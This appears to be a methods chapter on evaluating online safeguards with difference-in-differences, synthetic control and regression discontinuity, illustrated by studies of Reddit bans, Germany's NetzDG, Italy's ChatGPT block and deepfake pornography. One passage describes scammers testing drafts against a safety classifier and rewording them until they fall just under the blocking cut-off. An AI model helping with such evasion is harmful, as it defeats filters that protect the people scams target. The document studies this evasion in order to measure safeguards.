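The choice of outcome probably explains part of the contrast between 80% and 4%. A list of words typical of a banned forum includes its slang, which people may drop once the forum is gone, even if they remain just as hostile. A general toxicity score is less sensitive to slang, but ordinary swearing also raises it.

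Without a comparison group, the ban's effect on the amount of posting would look much larger. Users of the banned communities wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but the comparison group's comments also fell by 28%. The researchers had picked both groups from people who were active before the ban, some of whom would have drifted away from Reddit anyway.

Cima and colleagues also looked at individual users, because an average reduction of 4% could hide people who reacted badly. They found that toxicity rose by more than 0.1 for 5% of the remaining users, a large increase compared with the average score of about 0.14. However, this figure has no comparison group, and some people would have become that much more toxic without a ban. The spread of users' scores provides better evidence. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from the average,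 rose by 0.018 among users of the banned communities and by 0.006 in the comparison group. The ban therefore seems to have made some people more hostile, but probably fewer than 5%.

Cima and colleagues assumed there was no spillover because nobody belonged to both groups. But people from the banned communities could still argue with the comparison group in r/politics or r/worldnews. The comparison group's toxicity barely changed, so any spillover was probably small unless something else offset it.

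The number of people who left matters more for AI safeguards than the small average effect. A company that banned accounts and then measured only its remaining users would miss whatever the banned users did elsewhere.

### Germany's law on online hate

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) requires large social media platforms to remove hateful posts promptly. Fines of up to €50 million took effect on 1 January 2018. The law applied to the whole country at once, so no German town could serve as an untreated comparison. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) instead compared towns where they expected the law to have a larger effect with towns where they expected a smaller one.

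The study measured each town's exposure by how many Facebook followers per resident the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) had there. The party's page had become an important channel for anti-refugee posts. If online hate contributed to attacks, removing it should have reduced attacks most in towns with many followers. After the law, towns with a follower rate one standard deviation higher had 1% fewer anti-refugee incidents than they otherwise would have had.

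Few studies of moderation measure violence against people, so even a small effect is valuable. A non-profit organisation recorded 10,080 such incidents between 2016 and 2020, about 2,000 a year, so 1% is about 20 a year. The true national effect could be larger, because this design measures only differences between towns. If the law reduced attacks equally everywhere, the estimate would be zero. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries and estimated about 250 fewer hate crimes a year. That figure includes all kinds of hate crime, so it doesn't directly test the 1% estimate.

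The main threat to the town comparison is that attacks on refugees had peaked in early 2016 and were already declining. Towns with many AfD followers may have had more attacks to begin with, so their attacks could have fallen further even without the law. The researchers found that towns with many and few followers had similar trends before the law. Their results also held when they controlled for the number of refugees and the AfD's election results. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and survey respondents who used social media didn't become friendlier to refugees. This suggests that the law made attacks harder to organise without changing many people's attitudes.

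The online effects look bigger. Users whose tweets about refugees had been in the most toxic quarter before the law were 19% less toxic after it, relative to other users. For AfD followers, the relative fall was 5%. The 5% figure is probably more reliable, because people picked for unusually hateful tweets tend to look milder later even without a law, and following a party doesn't select people on their past tweets in the same way. The data also contain only tweets that survived moderation, so part of the fall comes from Twitter deleting hateful tweets, and it isn't clear how much comes from people writing fewer of them.

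In a later policy article, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) describe the law's effects as instant, both online and offline. That's a fair description of the timing, but it could easily give readers an exaggerated idea of how much violence the law prevented.

### Groups treated at different dates

Companies often release a change country by country, which economists call staggered adoption. For many years, researchers estimated the effect of such a change with one regression that had a term for each group, a term for each period and a single term for the treatment. This works if the effect stays the same size from the first day, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the effect grows.

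Suppose flagged messages in each of two countries would stay at 100 without a filter. The filter reduces them by 10 in its first month and by 30 in its second. One country gets the filter in month 2 and the other in month 3.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early country | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late country | 100 | 100 | 90 |

Between months 1 and 2, the late country has no filter yet, so it is a good comparison. The estimate is −10 − 0 = −10, which is correct. Between months 2 and 3, the late country gets the filter, and the regression uses the early country as its comparison. But the outcome in the early country is still falling because of its own filter, so this estimate is −10 − (−20) = +10. The regression averages the two estimates and gives an effect of zero, although the filter worked in both countries from the start.

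*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) proves that the standard regression always produces a weighted average of such two-group comparisons, including those that use already treated groups as the comparison. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2021) avoids the problem by estimating a separate effect for each launch date and each later period, using as comparisons only groups that don't have the treatment yet or never get it. In the example, this method estimates an effect of −10 for month 2 but can't estimate one for month 3, because no untreated country is left.

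Facebook's early growth is an example of staggered adoption. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined Facebook's arrival dates at 775 American colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey. They tested whether mental health worsened at colleges that had just gained access to Facebook, relative to colleges where access hadn't changed.

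An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and similar characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

The effect also grew with the length of students' exposure to Facebook, which is the pattern that biases the standard regression. The researchers repeated the analysis with several newer estimators and got similar results. They also allowed colleges that got Facebook early to follow a different trend from those that got it late. Finally, they compared students at the same college and in the same survey who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which doesn't require parallel trends between colleges.

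Comparing whole colleges also captured any harm to students who never joined Facebook, who could still suffer if friends began organising parties on it. If Braghieri and colleagues had compared users with non-users at the same college, this harm would have made the two groups look more alike and hidden part of the effect. For the same reason, a study of companion chatbots might do better to compare schools than individual pupils.

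Students reported their own symptoms, which leaves room for error, but the age of the product is a bigger limitation. The commentary *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the site had no content feed and no general photo sharing in those years, so the results describe a kind of social media that hardly exists any more. Chatbots change even faster, so a careful study of a safeguard may describe a discontinued model by the time it is published.

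### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT from 1 April 2023 until late April over privacy concerns. The block abruptly cut off one country's access to an AI system while neighbouring countries kept theirs, though it wasn't a safeguard in the sense used here. Two economists at Monash University, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the block to study the output of programmers on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They published two quite different sets of results.

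Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They measured output by releases, which are finished versions of a program published for others to install. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4%, and the ban reduced it by 1.2 percentage points.

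That is weak evidence for a claim about national productivity. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organisation, so a drop of 1.2 percentage points among them means about 23 fewer releases over two days. The main table reports 16 tests, covering four measures of activity in two groups of users over two periods, and only this drop reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the ban had no effect, 16 tests would still produce 0.8 such results on average. The broader measures of work showed no clear change.

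*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the earlier paper. It increased the sample to 36,374 users, added Spain to the comparison countries, and divided users by experience instead of affiliation. It also used broader measures of output, such as whether someone saved any new code or closed any reported problem that day. This time the ban seemed to help. The chance that an Italian user produced any output on a given day rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 5%, relative to users in the other countries. Newer users accounted for the increase, with a rise of about 10%, while experienced users showed almost none. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing beginners down.

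The larger sample gives little support to the original result. The estimated fall in the chance of a release shrank from 1.2 percentage points to 0.17, with a margin of error that includes zero. The 2024 paper overstates the agreement when it describes its estimates for releases as confirming the earlier ones.

The new increase is doubtful too. In the first two days of the ban, activity in Italy rose by less than 0.2 points. Most of the 1.2-point effect comes from a 1-point fall in the comparison countries. Those two days were the Monday and Tuesday before Easter, when many people, especially in Spain, take time off. If Italians took less time off that week than people in the comparison countries, the difference would look like an effect of the ban. As a placebo test, the researchers looked at actions that ChatGPT can't help with, such as creating a wiki page, and found no effect. But these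 actions are rare, so the test could easily miss a small drop caused by the holiday.

Having 36,000 users doesn't solve this problem, because a holiday or a strike affects everyone in a country at once. For such events, the study has only one treated country and three comparison countries. Its margins of error don't reflect this, because they are calculated as if users were independent.

In a further revision, Kreitmeir and Raschky let Italy and the comparison countries follow separate trends. The overall increase fell to 0.6 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The only clear overall change was that Italians closed fewer reported problems, and that became borderline after a correction for the number of tests. Newer users still had more of their proposed changes accepted. The most reasonable reading is that the ban had no systematic effect on average output, and perhaps a modest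 effect on certain tasks. However, a few days of data on either side of the ban is not much for estimating a trend.

Losing ChatGPT may still have affected the people who relied on it, even though the average effect was close to zero. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians quickly looked for ways around the block. Google's index of searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make users appear to be in another country, was 52 points higher than expected on the first working day and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. Some people very probably got back into ChatGPT, but these figures don't measure how many.

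Circumvention dilutes the measured effect. If a fifth of Italian developers used ChatGPT for work and half of them evaded the ban, only a tenth of developers would have lost access. Even a 20% fall in their output would then reduce the average by just 2%. The 2024 study's margin of error for the first two days was nearly ±5%, so it couldn't have detected a drop that small. A company that blocks a feature in one country likewise needs to estimate how many users got around the block before it concludes that the feature didn't matter.

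### Change.org's delayed launch in Australia

A staggered release can give much better evidence if researchers choose their outcomes in advance and have more than a few days of data. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. After testing the tool, the site launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada, and in Australia ten weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) compared petitions from the four countries during those ten weeks with petitions from the 64 weeks before testing began.

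The researchers publicly registered their main analysis in advance, including the main measure of success, whether a petition received a comment within 30 days. This makes it much harder to switch to another outcome after seeing the results. They also left out the 27 weeks of testing because they didn't know which users had the tool then.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the tool | 95% interval |
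|---|---|---|
| Median length | +55 words | +49 to +62 |
| Reading level | +1.5 school grades | +1.2 to +1.8 |
| Petitions with a comment within 30 days | −1.1 points | −4.1 to +1.9 |
| Petitions with at least 10 signatures | −4.7 points | −7.7 to −1.6 |

The tool also made petitions about 9% more similar to one another. People who rated a sample thought the petitions produced with access to the tool were better written and more persuasive, but these petitions attracted no more support. If Corpus and colleagues had studied only the text, they would probably have judged the tool a success.

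The researchers measured the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not people used it. They estimated that people with access used it for more than half of their petitions. Comparing users with non-users would have reintroduced selection bias, since people who accept a machine's draft may already care less about their petition.

Corpus and colleagues tested the parallel trends assumption before the launch and again after Australia had the tool. The countries followed similar trends in both periods. The second check was possible only because the comparison group eventually got the tool too. But the number of people writing petitions followed different trends across countries before the launch, so for that question the researchers used a forecast instead of difference-in-differences and found no clear change.

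The study also looked at people who had written more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions that received a comment fell from 30% to 25%. But the odds of receiving a comment fell at least as steeply among people who had the tool both times. Second petitions seem to do worse in general, so this comparison adds little evidence that the tool did harm.

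The weakest point is that the main comparison depends on a single country, Australia. The ten weeks ran until mid-December 2023, so they included Australia's October referendum on an Indigenous advisory body. If the campaign made Australians more willing to sign petitions, the tool would look worse than it was. Adding New Zealand and India to the comparison gave similar results, which makes this bias less likely.

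A chatbot company could release a filter this way too. It would need to record the launch date in each country and run its safety classifier silently in the countries still waiting, so that it counted harmful messages the same way everywhere. People in those countries would go without the filter for some weeks, which is hard to defend if the company could have protected them sooner. But many launches are staggered anyway, for reasons such as translation or local law. If each wave included several countries, one country's election or holiday would affect the comparison much less.

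## Synthetic comparison series and the movement of harm to other services

Difference-in-differences needs a comparison group that was already moving in parallel with the treated one. Often no single unaffected place fits, even when there are dozens to choose from. Synthetic control combines several of them into a weighted average that tracked the treated unit before the change, and uses that average as the counterfactual afterwards. For example, the study of Germany's online hate law compared Germany with a mix of 21 other countries.

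### Building the series

Researchers call the unaffected units the donor pool. Suppose a company switches on a filter in one country in month 4. It counts flagged messages per 100,000 users there and in three countries without the filter.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the filter | 100 | 110 | 120 | 105 |
| Donor A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Donor B | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
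| Donor C | 300 | 280 | 310 | 290 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

No single donor resembles the treated country. A is flat, B rises twice as fast as the treated country, and C is at a different level. But the average of A and B matches the treated country exactly for the first three months. In month 4 that average is 130 and the treated country is at 105, so the estimated effect is −25. Difference-in-differences between months 3 and 4 would have given −15 with A as the comparison and −35 with B.

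In practice, software searches for the weights. If Y₁ₜ is the treated unit's outcome in period t, Yⱼₜ is the outcome of donor j, and wⱼ is that donor's weight, the software minimises

Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ·Yⱼₜ)²

over the periods before the change. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the synthetic series is always an average of real places. The drawback is that an average can't grow faster than its fastest-growing member. If the treated unit is outgrowing every donor, no set of weights will keep up with it.

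From 1 January 2023, Louisiana required websites on which more than a third of the content is pornographic to check visitors' ages. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, built a synthetic Louisiana from Google searches in other states. For Pornhub searches, the mixture was 31% Alabama, 16% Oklahoma, 15% Maryland, 15% Illinois and 13% Delaware, with five other states making up the rest. The weights mean only that this mixture searched for Pornhub in much the same pattern as Louisiana during 2022, so they can include states with little obvious connection to it, such as Maryland and Delaware. The match is fairly convincing because it held over 52 weeks. With 50 donors, some mixture would fit three data points by luck.

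After the law took effect, Louisiana's searches for Pornhub were about 35 points below the synthetic series, on a scale where 100 is the busiest week.

### Placebo ranking

A synthetic series never fits perfectly, so some gap will appear after the change even if the change did nothing. To find out how large such gaps tend to be, researchers run the same analysis on each donor as a placebo test. They square each unit's gaps, average them separately for the periods before and after the change, and divide:

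ratio = (mean squared gap after) / (mean squared gap before)

The division matters because a unit that fitted badly from the start will have large gaps afterwards whatever happens. Researchers then rank the treated unit's ratio among all N units, counting the treated unit itself:

p = rank / N

If the change had no effect and the treated unit is otherwise like the donors, the treated unit is equally likely to have any rank. With ten units, it will rank first one time in ten, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however much the treated series rises. More years of data can improve the fit, but they don't lower this minimum, which depends on the number of units.

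### Deepfake pornography after the TAKE IT DOWN vote

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) examines whether people then posted more or less deepfake pornography on other sites.

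Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected 48 weeks of posts from the anonymous forum 4chan and from two pornographic sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. The treated units were the parts of each site where people share or request deepfakes, and the donors were the same site's other pornographic sections. On 4chan, the treated unit was a request board. The researchers read 1,000 of its opening posts and found that 86% asked for fake explicit images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates.

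| Section | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Rank | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 posts | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | +111 newly active contributors | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +11 newly active contributors | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
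| 4chan, requests | +3,294 posts | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

These gaps are large, given that the deepfake section of Website A averaged about 1,500 posts a week over the whole period and 4chan's request board about 10,000. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the 4chan result as significant because it has the lowest p-value available, which seems too generous when one board in ten would produce a result that extreme by chance. Still, a section on each of the three sites ranked first, which is hard to attribute to chance, though it is much less clear that the vote and the closure caused the rise.

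The study treats the two events as a single intervention, although they could easily have had opposite effects. If fear of prosecution had cut posting on Website A by 200 a week, and people arriving from MrDeepfakes had added 937, the gap would be 737. A rise in posting therefore doesn't show that the law deterred no one.

The closed site also looks too small for its former posters to account for most of the rise. Over about seven years, 1,880 people contributed 48,734 posts to MrDeepfakes, or roughly 134 a week. It was probably busier than that by the end, but Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts per week. Website A also gained over 2,500 extra contributors in 23 weeks, more than had ever posted on MrDeepfakes, though that total counts some people twice because anyone who returns after two months of silence is "newly active" again. Former viewers of MrDeepfakes may have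 started making requests elsewhere, which could explain part of the increase on 4chan.

#### A rise that began too early

On Website A, posting diverged from the synthetic series in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. This could be an anticipation effect, a response to a change before it happens. The bill had been before Congress since February, and users may have followed its progress. But they probably couldn't have foreseen that a service provider would drop MrDeepfakes in May.

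Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with the change dated to 16 March. The average gap in posts rose only slightly, from 737 to 763 a week, but the ratio of squared gaps rose from 79 to 635 because the weeks of early divergence no longer counted as a poor fit before the change. A break in mid-March therefore fits the data much better than one at the end of April. The researchers consider their main result robust because the gap persists, but the better fit for mid-March is also a good reason to doubt that the vote or the closure set off the rise.

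They chose 16 March because it was the deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act for a wide range of websites to assess the risk of illegal content. The regulator Ofcom had announced two weeks earlier that it would enforce the rule. The Act covers all three sites, and 4chan and Website B later received formal notices. British enforcement could have pushed users from one site to another, just as American law could, and their effects can't be separated here. British enforcement may also have affected the donor sections, which are supposed to be untouched.

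4chan has a different timing problem, because the whole site was down from 14 to 25 April and came back three days before the vote on 28 April. The request board was below its synthetic series before the outage and rose above it after the vote, while 4chan was still recovering. The outage also hit the donor boards, so the synthetic series accounts for some of its effect, but the boards may have recovered at different speeds. A temporary difference in recovery wouldn't explain a gap that lasted until September, though it does make it impossible to date the start of the rise.

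#### Better image tools

The most serious rival explanation is that deepfakes were getting easier to make. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image models adapted to depict a particular real person, which had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Making such a model takes as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. The number of these models began to grow faster after August 2024, when the image model Flux came out.

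This trend affects deepfake sections much more than sections for ordinary photographs and videos. A synthetic series can match the growth up to April 2025, but if better tools then made deepfakes grow even faster, the donors wouldn't show that extra growth. The whole difference would look like an effect of the vote and the closure.

The results from Website B fit this explanation well. Only the section for AI-generated images clearly grew, and that label also covers pictures of people who don't exist. The sections for fakes and celebrities, which are more specific to real people, showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that users may have stopped applying labels that could get them into trouble, which would produce the same pattern. A better donor pool would include AI-generated images of invented people, because those benefit from the same tools but don't break the new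 law.

Civitai, the site that hosted most of the adapted models, banned all models of real people during the same weeks, in May 2025. Some people who could no longer download a model may have asked strangers on 4chan to make the images for them.

The study is reasonable evidence that deepfake posting on these sites didn't fall sharply in the five months after the vote, but it doesn't establish that the vote and the closure increased posting. If better tools would have driven posting even higher without the law, the law may have prevented some deepfakes, though nobody can count how many.

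### Displacement and the net effect

MrDeepfakes grew out of an earlier ban. Reddit closed its deepfake community in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many members moved to the new site, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Ding and colleagues want researchers to study how such measures affect other technologies, since a measure aimed at one site can change what happens on many others.

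For any safeguard, the sum is simple to write down:

net reduction in harm = harm prevented on the service − harm added elsewhere

Harm can move to a closely related service, as when people kept using Grok's own site and app after X tightened the version on X. The displacement rate is the increase in harm elsewhere divided by the reduction on the service with the safeguard. A rate of 0 means that no harm moves, and a rate of 1 means that all of it moves and the safeguard achieves nothing overall. At rates in between, displacement is partial and total harm still falls, provided that the harm is no worse in its new location.

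A company can count what happens on its own service, but it rarely sees how much harm moves to other services. The best estimates of that movement come from studies of other online markets and communities.

#### Sex advertising after FOSTA-SESTA

In March 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA-SESTA, a package of laws that made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking. Within about two weeks, the classifieds site Craigslist removed its personal ads and the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertising. *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared 153 American cities by how heavily advertisers there had used the two sites. If the ads moved elsewhere, other sites should have grown most in the cities that had relied on Craigslist and Backpage.

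For every 100 adverts that disappeared, an average of 40.5 extra adverts appeared on other sites in the months after the closures, rising to 73 by the seventh month. The net reduction was therefore about 60 adverts per 100 removed on average, but only 27 by the seventh month. If the researchers had stopped measuring after the first month or two, the closures would have looked much more successful. More than three-quarters of the extra adverts appeared on sites based outside the United States, where the law couldn't reach them.

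The number of adverts doesn't measure harm directly, so Zeng and colleagues also looked at reported trafficking cases, arrests for prostitution, murders of women, and rapes. None of them changed detectably. The researchers describe these null results as precise. That is fair for rapes, where the standard error allows for roughly a 4% fall to an 8% rise, but for trafficking cases the range runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than a quarter, so the law could have greatly reduced or increased trafficking without this study detecting it.

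#### Communities that moved after a ban

Reddit quarantined The_Donald in 2019 and stopped most of its members from posting there in February 2020. The moderators had already set up a separate website, and many members moved to it. Members of Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, also moved to a separate website after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, fitted an interrupted time series to each community, using Reddit posts from the 120 days before the move and posts on the new site from the 120 days after.

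Daily posts fell by 55% for The_Donald and by 73% for Incels, measured against their earlier averages, and both communities attracted fewer newcomers. Posts per member rose, mainly because less active members did not move to the new sites. To check whether the ban had provoked members to post more, the researchers matched 8,651 users of The_Donald who kept the same name on both sites. These users had been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted about 43% less after the move.

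Among The_Donald's posts about its usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that a classifier scored as highly toxic rose 42% relative to its earlier average. The matched users also became more toxic, so the increase was not due only to which users moved. Incels showed no significant change.

If the 42% increase applied to all of The_Donald's posts, the number of toxic posts would still have fallen, to 0.45 × 1.42, or about 64% of its earlier level. Whether that is an improvement depends on what toxic posts lead to. Twenty angry people who encourage each other may be more dangerous than a hundred who mostly complain. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues leave the question open because nobody has established how online toxicity translates into violence.

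#### Age checks on pornography sites

Other states soon copied Louisiana's law. By January 2026, 25 of them had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Pornhub began checking ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly all the other states in the study. XVideos, its largest rival, is based in the Czech Republic and ignored the laws.

Lang and colleagues estimated the effect for the states together, using a version of synthetic control that handles several treated units with different starting dates. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos rose by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same figures.

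The 48% rise in searches for XVideos offset only part of the 51% fall in searches for Pornhub, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches. If Pornhub started with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub lost 153 and XVideos gained 48. The displacement rate was therefore about 31%, and searches for the two sites together fell from 400 to 295.

The true displacement was probably higher, because the two sites have only about 40% of the market and users may have gone to others. VPNs also distort the figures, as they did during Italy's ChatGPT ban. If someone in Texas searches for Pornhub through a server in California, the search disappears from a treated state and may turn up in a comparison state, which exaggerates the drop. The laws were meant to protect children, but Google's figures don't include ages, so the whole decline could in principle have come from adults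 who didn't want to show identification.

The study is more reassuring about anticipation. States passed these laws weeks or months before they took effect, so the researchers could test both dates. They ran 3,200 versions of the analysis with different dates, methods and definitions. The only results that didn't go in the direction they had predicted came from versions that dated the change from the day a law passed rather than the day it took effect. In Texas, where a court challenge delayed the law, searches for Pornhub fell only once the law was in force and the site had left. People seem to have reacted to the block itself and hardly at all to the news that it was coming. People who upload illegal images have more reason to follow the news than people who view legal ones, so this doesn't rule out anticipation on Website A.

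#### Copies of banned models

The Civitai ban is the example closest to AI safeguards. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai acted because of pressure from payment processors and new laws. Two researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users had some warning and organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced over 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models.

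That is about one in ten. The copies are also harder to find, because they have names like "Test model" and don't show up in a search for the person they depict. Users have to look them up on a separate website that the archivists built, so the ban probably reduced casual use. But each model can produce any number of images, and the archivists may have saved the popular ones first. If the copied tenth had accounted for half of all downloads, the displacement rate by use could be closer to 50%. The count also leaves out copies that people had already saved on their own computers.

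### When a safeguard still reduces total harm

All these measures seem to have displaced some activity without displacing all of it.

| Measure | What fell | Share that reappeared elsewhere | What the share leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure of sex advertising sites | Adverts | 41% on average, 73% by month seven | Growth that was equal in every city |
| Age checks | Searches for Pornhub | 31% | VPN users and smaller sites |
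| Restriction of The_Donald | Posts | 45% | Members who went to other sites |
| Ban of Incels | Posts | 27% | Members who went to other sites |
| Civitai's ban | Models of real people | About 10% | Private copies and differences in popularity |

Since nearly everything left out would raise the shares, they are best read as lower limits. They also measure activity. If the displaced activity is worse than the original, because the new site has no moderators or ignores the police, then a partial displacement of activity can be a complete displacement of harm. Let d be the displacement rate and s the harm done by each displaced item relative to an original one:

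net reduction = harm prevented on the service × (1 − d × s)

Total harm falls as long as s is less than 1/d. For the sex adverts in month seven, 1/d was 1/0.73, or about 1.4, so the benefit would have vanished if an advert on an offshore site did about 40% more harm than one on Backpage, which is plausible. With the Civitai models, each copy would have to do ten times as much harm as an original to cancel the benefit.

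Much of the difference between the cases comes from how easy it was to find a substitute. Sites that replaced Backpage looked and worked much like it, and nearly all of them appeared in Google's top 20 results for searches such as "Backpage alternative site". Someone who wants a banned Civitai model, however, has to know that the archive exists. Forums also depend on strangers finding them, which happens more often on Reddit than on a standalone website. A ban can therefore prevent others from joining even if it doesn't stop committed members.

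Chatbot safeguards probably vary in the same way. A scammer who needs a thousand emails a day has a strong incentive to try another chatbot after a refusal, and can download a model that no company supervises. A teenager who asks about self-harm late at night may not try anything else. Two filters could therefore produce the same drop in harmful requests at a company, even if one prevents most of the harm and the other mainly moves it to a competitor. Displacement should also shrink when several large providers adopt a safeguard at about the same time, because the nearest substitutes then refuse as well.

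## Cut-off scores, reviewer differences and outages

When a company switches on a filter for all its users at once, there is no unaffected country or community to compare them with. But the filter acts on only some messages, and the company knows the rule for which ones. Suppose a safety classifier scores each message from 0 to 1, and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.80 or more. It will block a message that scores 0.801 and let through one that scores 0.799, although the two are probably about equally dangerous. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below such a cut-off, and treats the jump in the outcome there as the effect of the filter.

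### How the comparison works

In an invented example, the outcome is the share of users who write another high-risk message within a week. Without the filter, it would rise steadily with the score of the first message, from 20% at 0.70 to 40% at 0.90. The filter lowers it by 10 percentage points wherever it acts. If users are spread evenly across the scores, the estimated effect depends on how close to the cut-off the researcher looks.

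| Users compared | Below the cut-off | Above the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within 0.10 of 0.80 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Scores within 0.01 of 0.80 | 29.5% | 20.5% | −9 points |
| Trend on each side, extended to 0.80 | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The widest comparison makes the filter look useless, because users above the cut-off were in more danger to begin with. Looking only at scores very near 0.80 removes most of this error, and fitting a line on each side removes the rest. With S for the score, Y for the outcome and c for the cut-off, the effect is

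τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

The arrows mean that the score s approaches c from above or from below. Researchers usually estimate τ with a regression in which Above equals 1 for scores of c or more:

Y = β₀ + β₁·(S − c) + β₂·Above + β₃·(S − c)·Above + ε

This is the equation for an interrupted time series, with the score in place of time. The jump is β₂, or −10 points in the example.

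Researchers must choose a bandwidth, h, which is the greatest distance from the cut-off at which a case is still included. A wide bandwidth brings in more data, but the true relationship may curve, and fitting a straight line to a curve can create a false jump. A narrow bandwidth avoids that problem but leaves fewer cases, so the estimate is noisier. Standard software picks the h that should minimise the combined error from both sources. It also gives cases nearer the cut-off more weight, often with the formula 1 − |S − c|/h. If h is 0.05, a case 0.01 from the cut-off gets a weight of 0.8 and a case 0.04 away gets 0.2. Careful researchers then repeat the analysis with other bandwidths to check whether the result holds.

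The design fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they land on. A scammer who can test drafts against the classifier will reword a message until it scores 0.79. Messages just below the cut-off would then come from unusually determined scammers, and messages just above it from careless ones. This kind of manipulation causes too many cases to pile up on one side, so the McCrary test checks whether the number of cases jumps at the cut-off.

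Often the score doesn't settle the matter alone. Users may report a message that scored below the cut-off, and another rule may exempt one that scored above it. Suppose the company blocks 10% of messages just below the cut-off and 60% of those just above. Crossing the cut-off raises the chance of a block by only 50 points, so researchers divide one jump by the other:

effect = (jump in the outcome at c) / (jump in the share treated at c)

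If the outcome falls by 5 points at the cut-off, the effect of a block is −5/0.5, or −10 points. Economists call this version a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

Whichever version researchers use, the result holds only for borderline cases. If a filter had a large effect on users who score 0.99 but none on those who score 0.80, the estimate would be zero. This is a serious limit for a safeguard meant mainly to stop the worst cases. It matters less to a company deciding whether to move the cut-off slightly, because that would affect only borderline cases.

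### Hidden and deleted comments on Facebook

Facebook runs a classifier that looks for violence and incitement in comments, with one cut-off for hiding a comment and a higher one for deleting it. Other users can still see a hidden comment by changing a setting to show all comments. They see no trace of a deleted comment, and its author gets a warning. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) used both cut-offs to study 412 million comments that American adults wrote between June and August 2022. Cheng worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

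For each discussion thread, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cut-off and counted what people wrote after it. They did the same for each user. They measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The cut-offs were fuzzy because user reports and other automated systems also affected which comments stayed up.

| Effect of deletion on | Average just below the cut-off | Effect | 95% interval |
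|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments in short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
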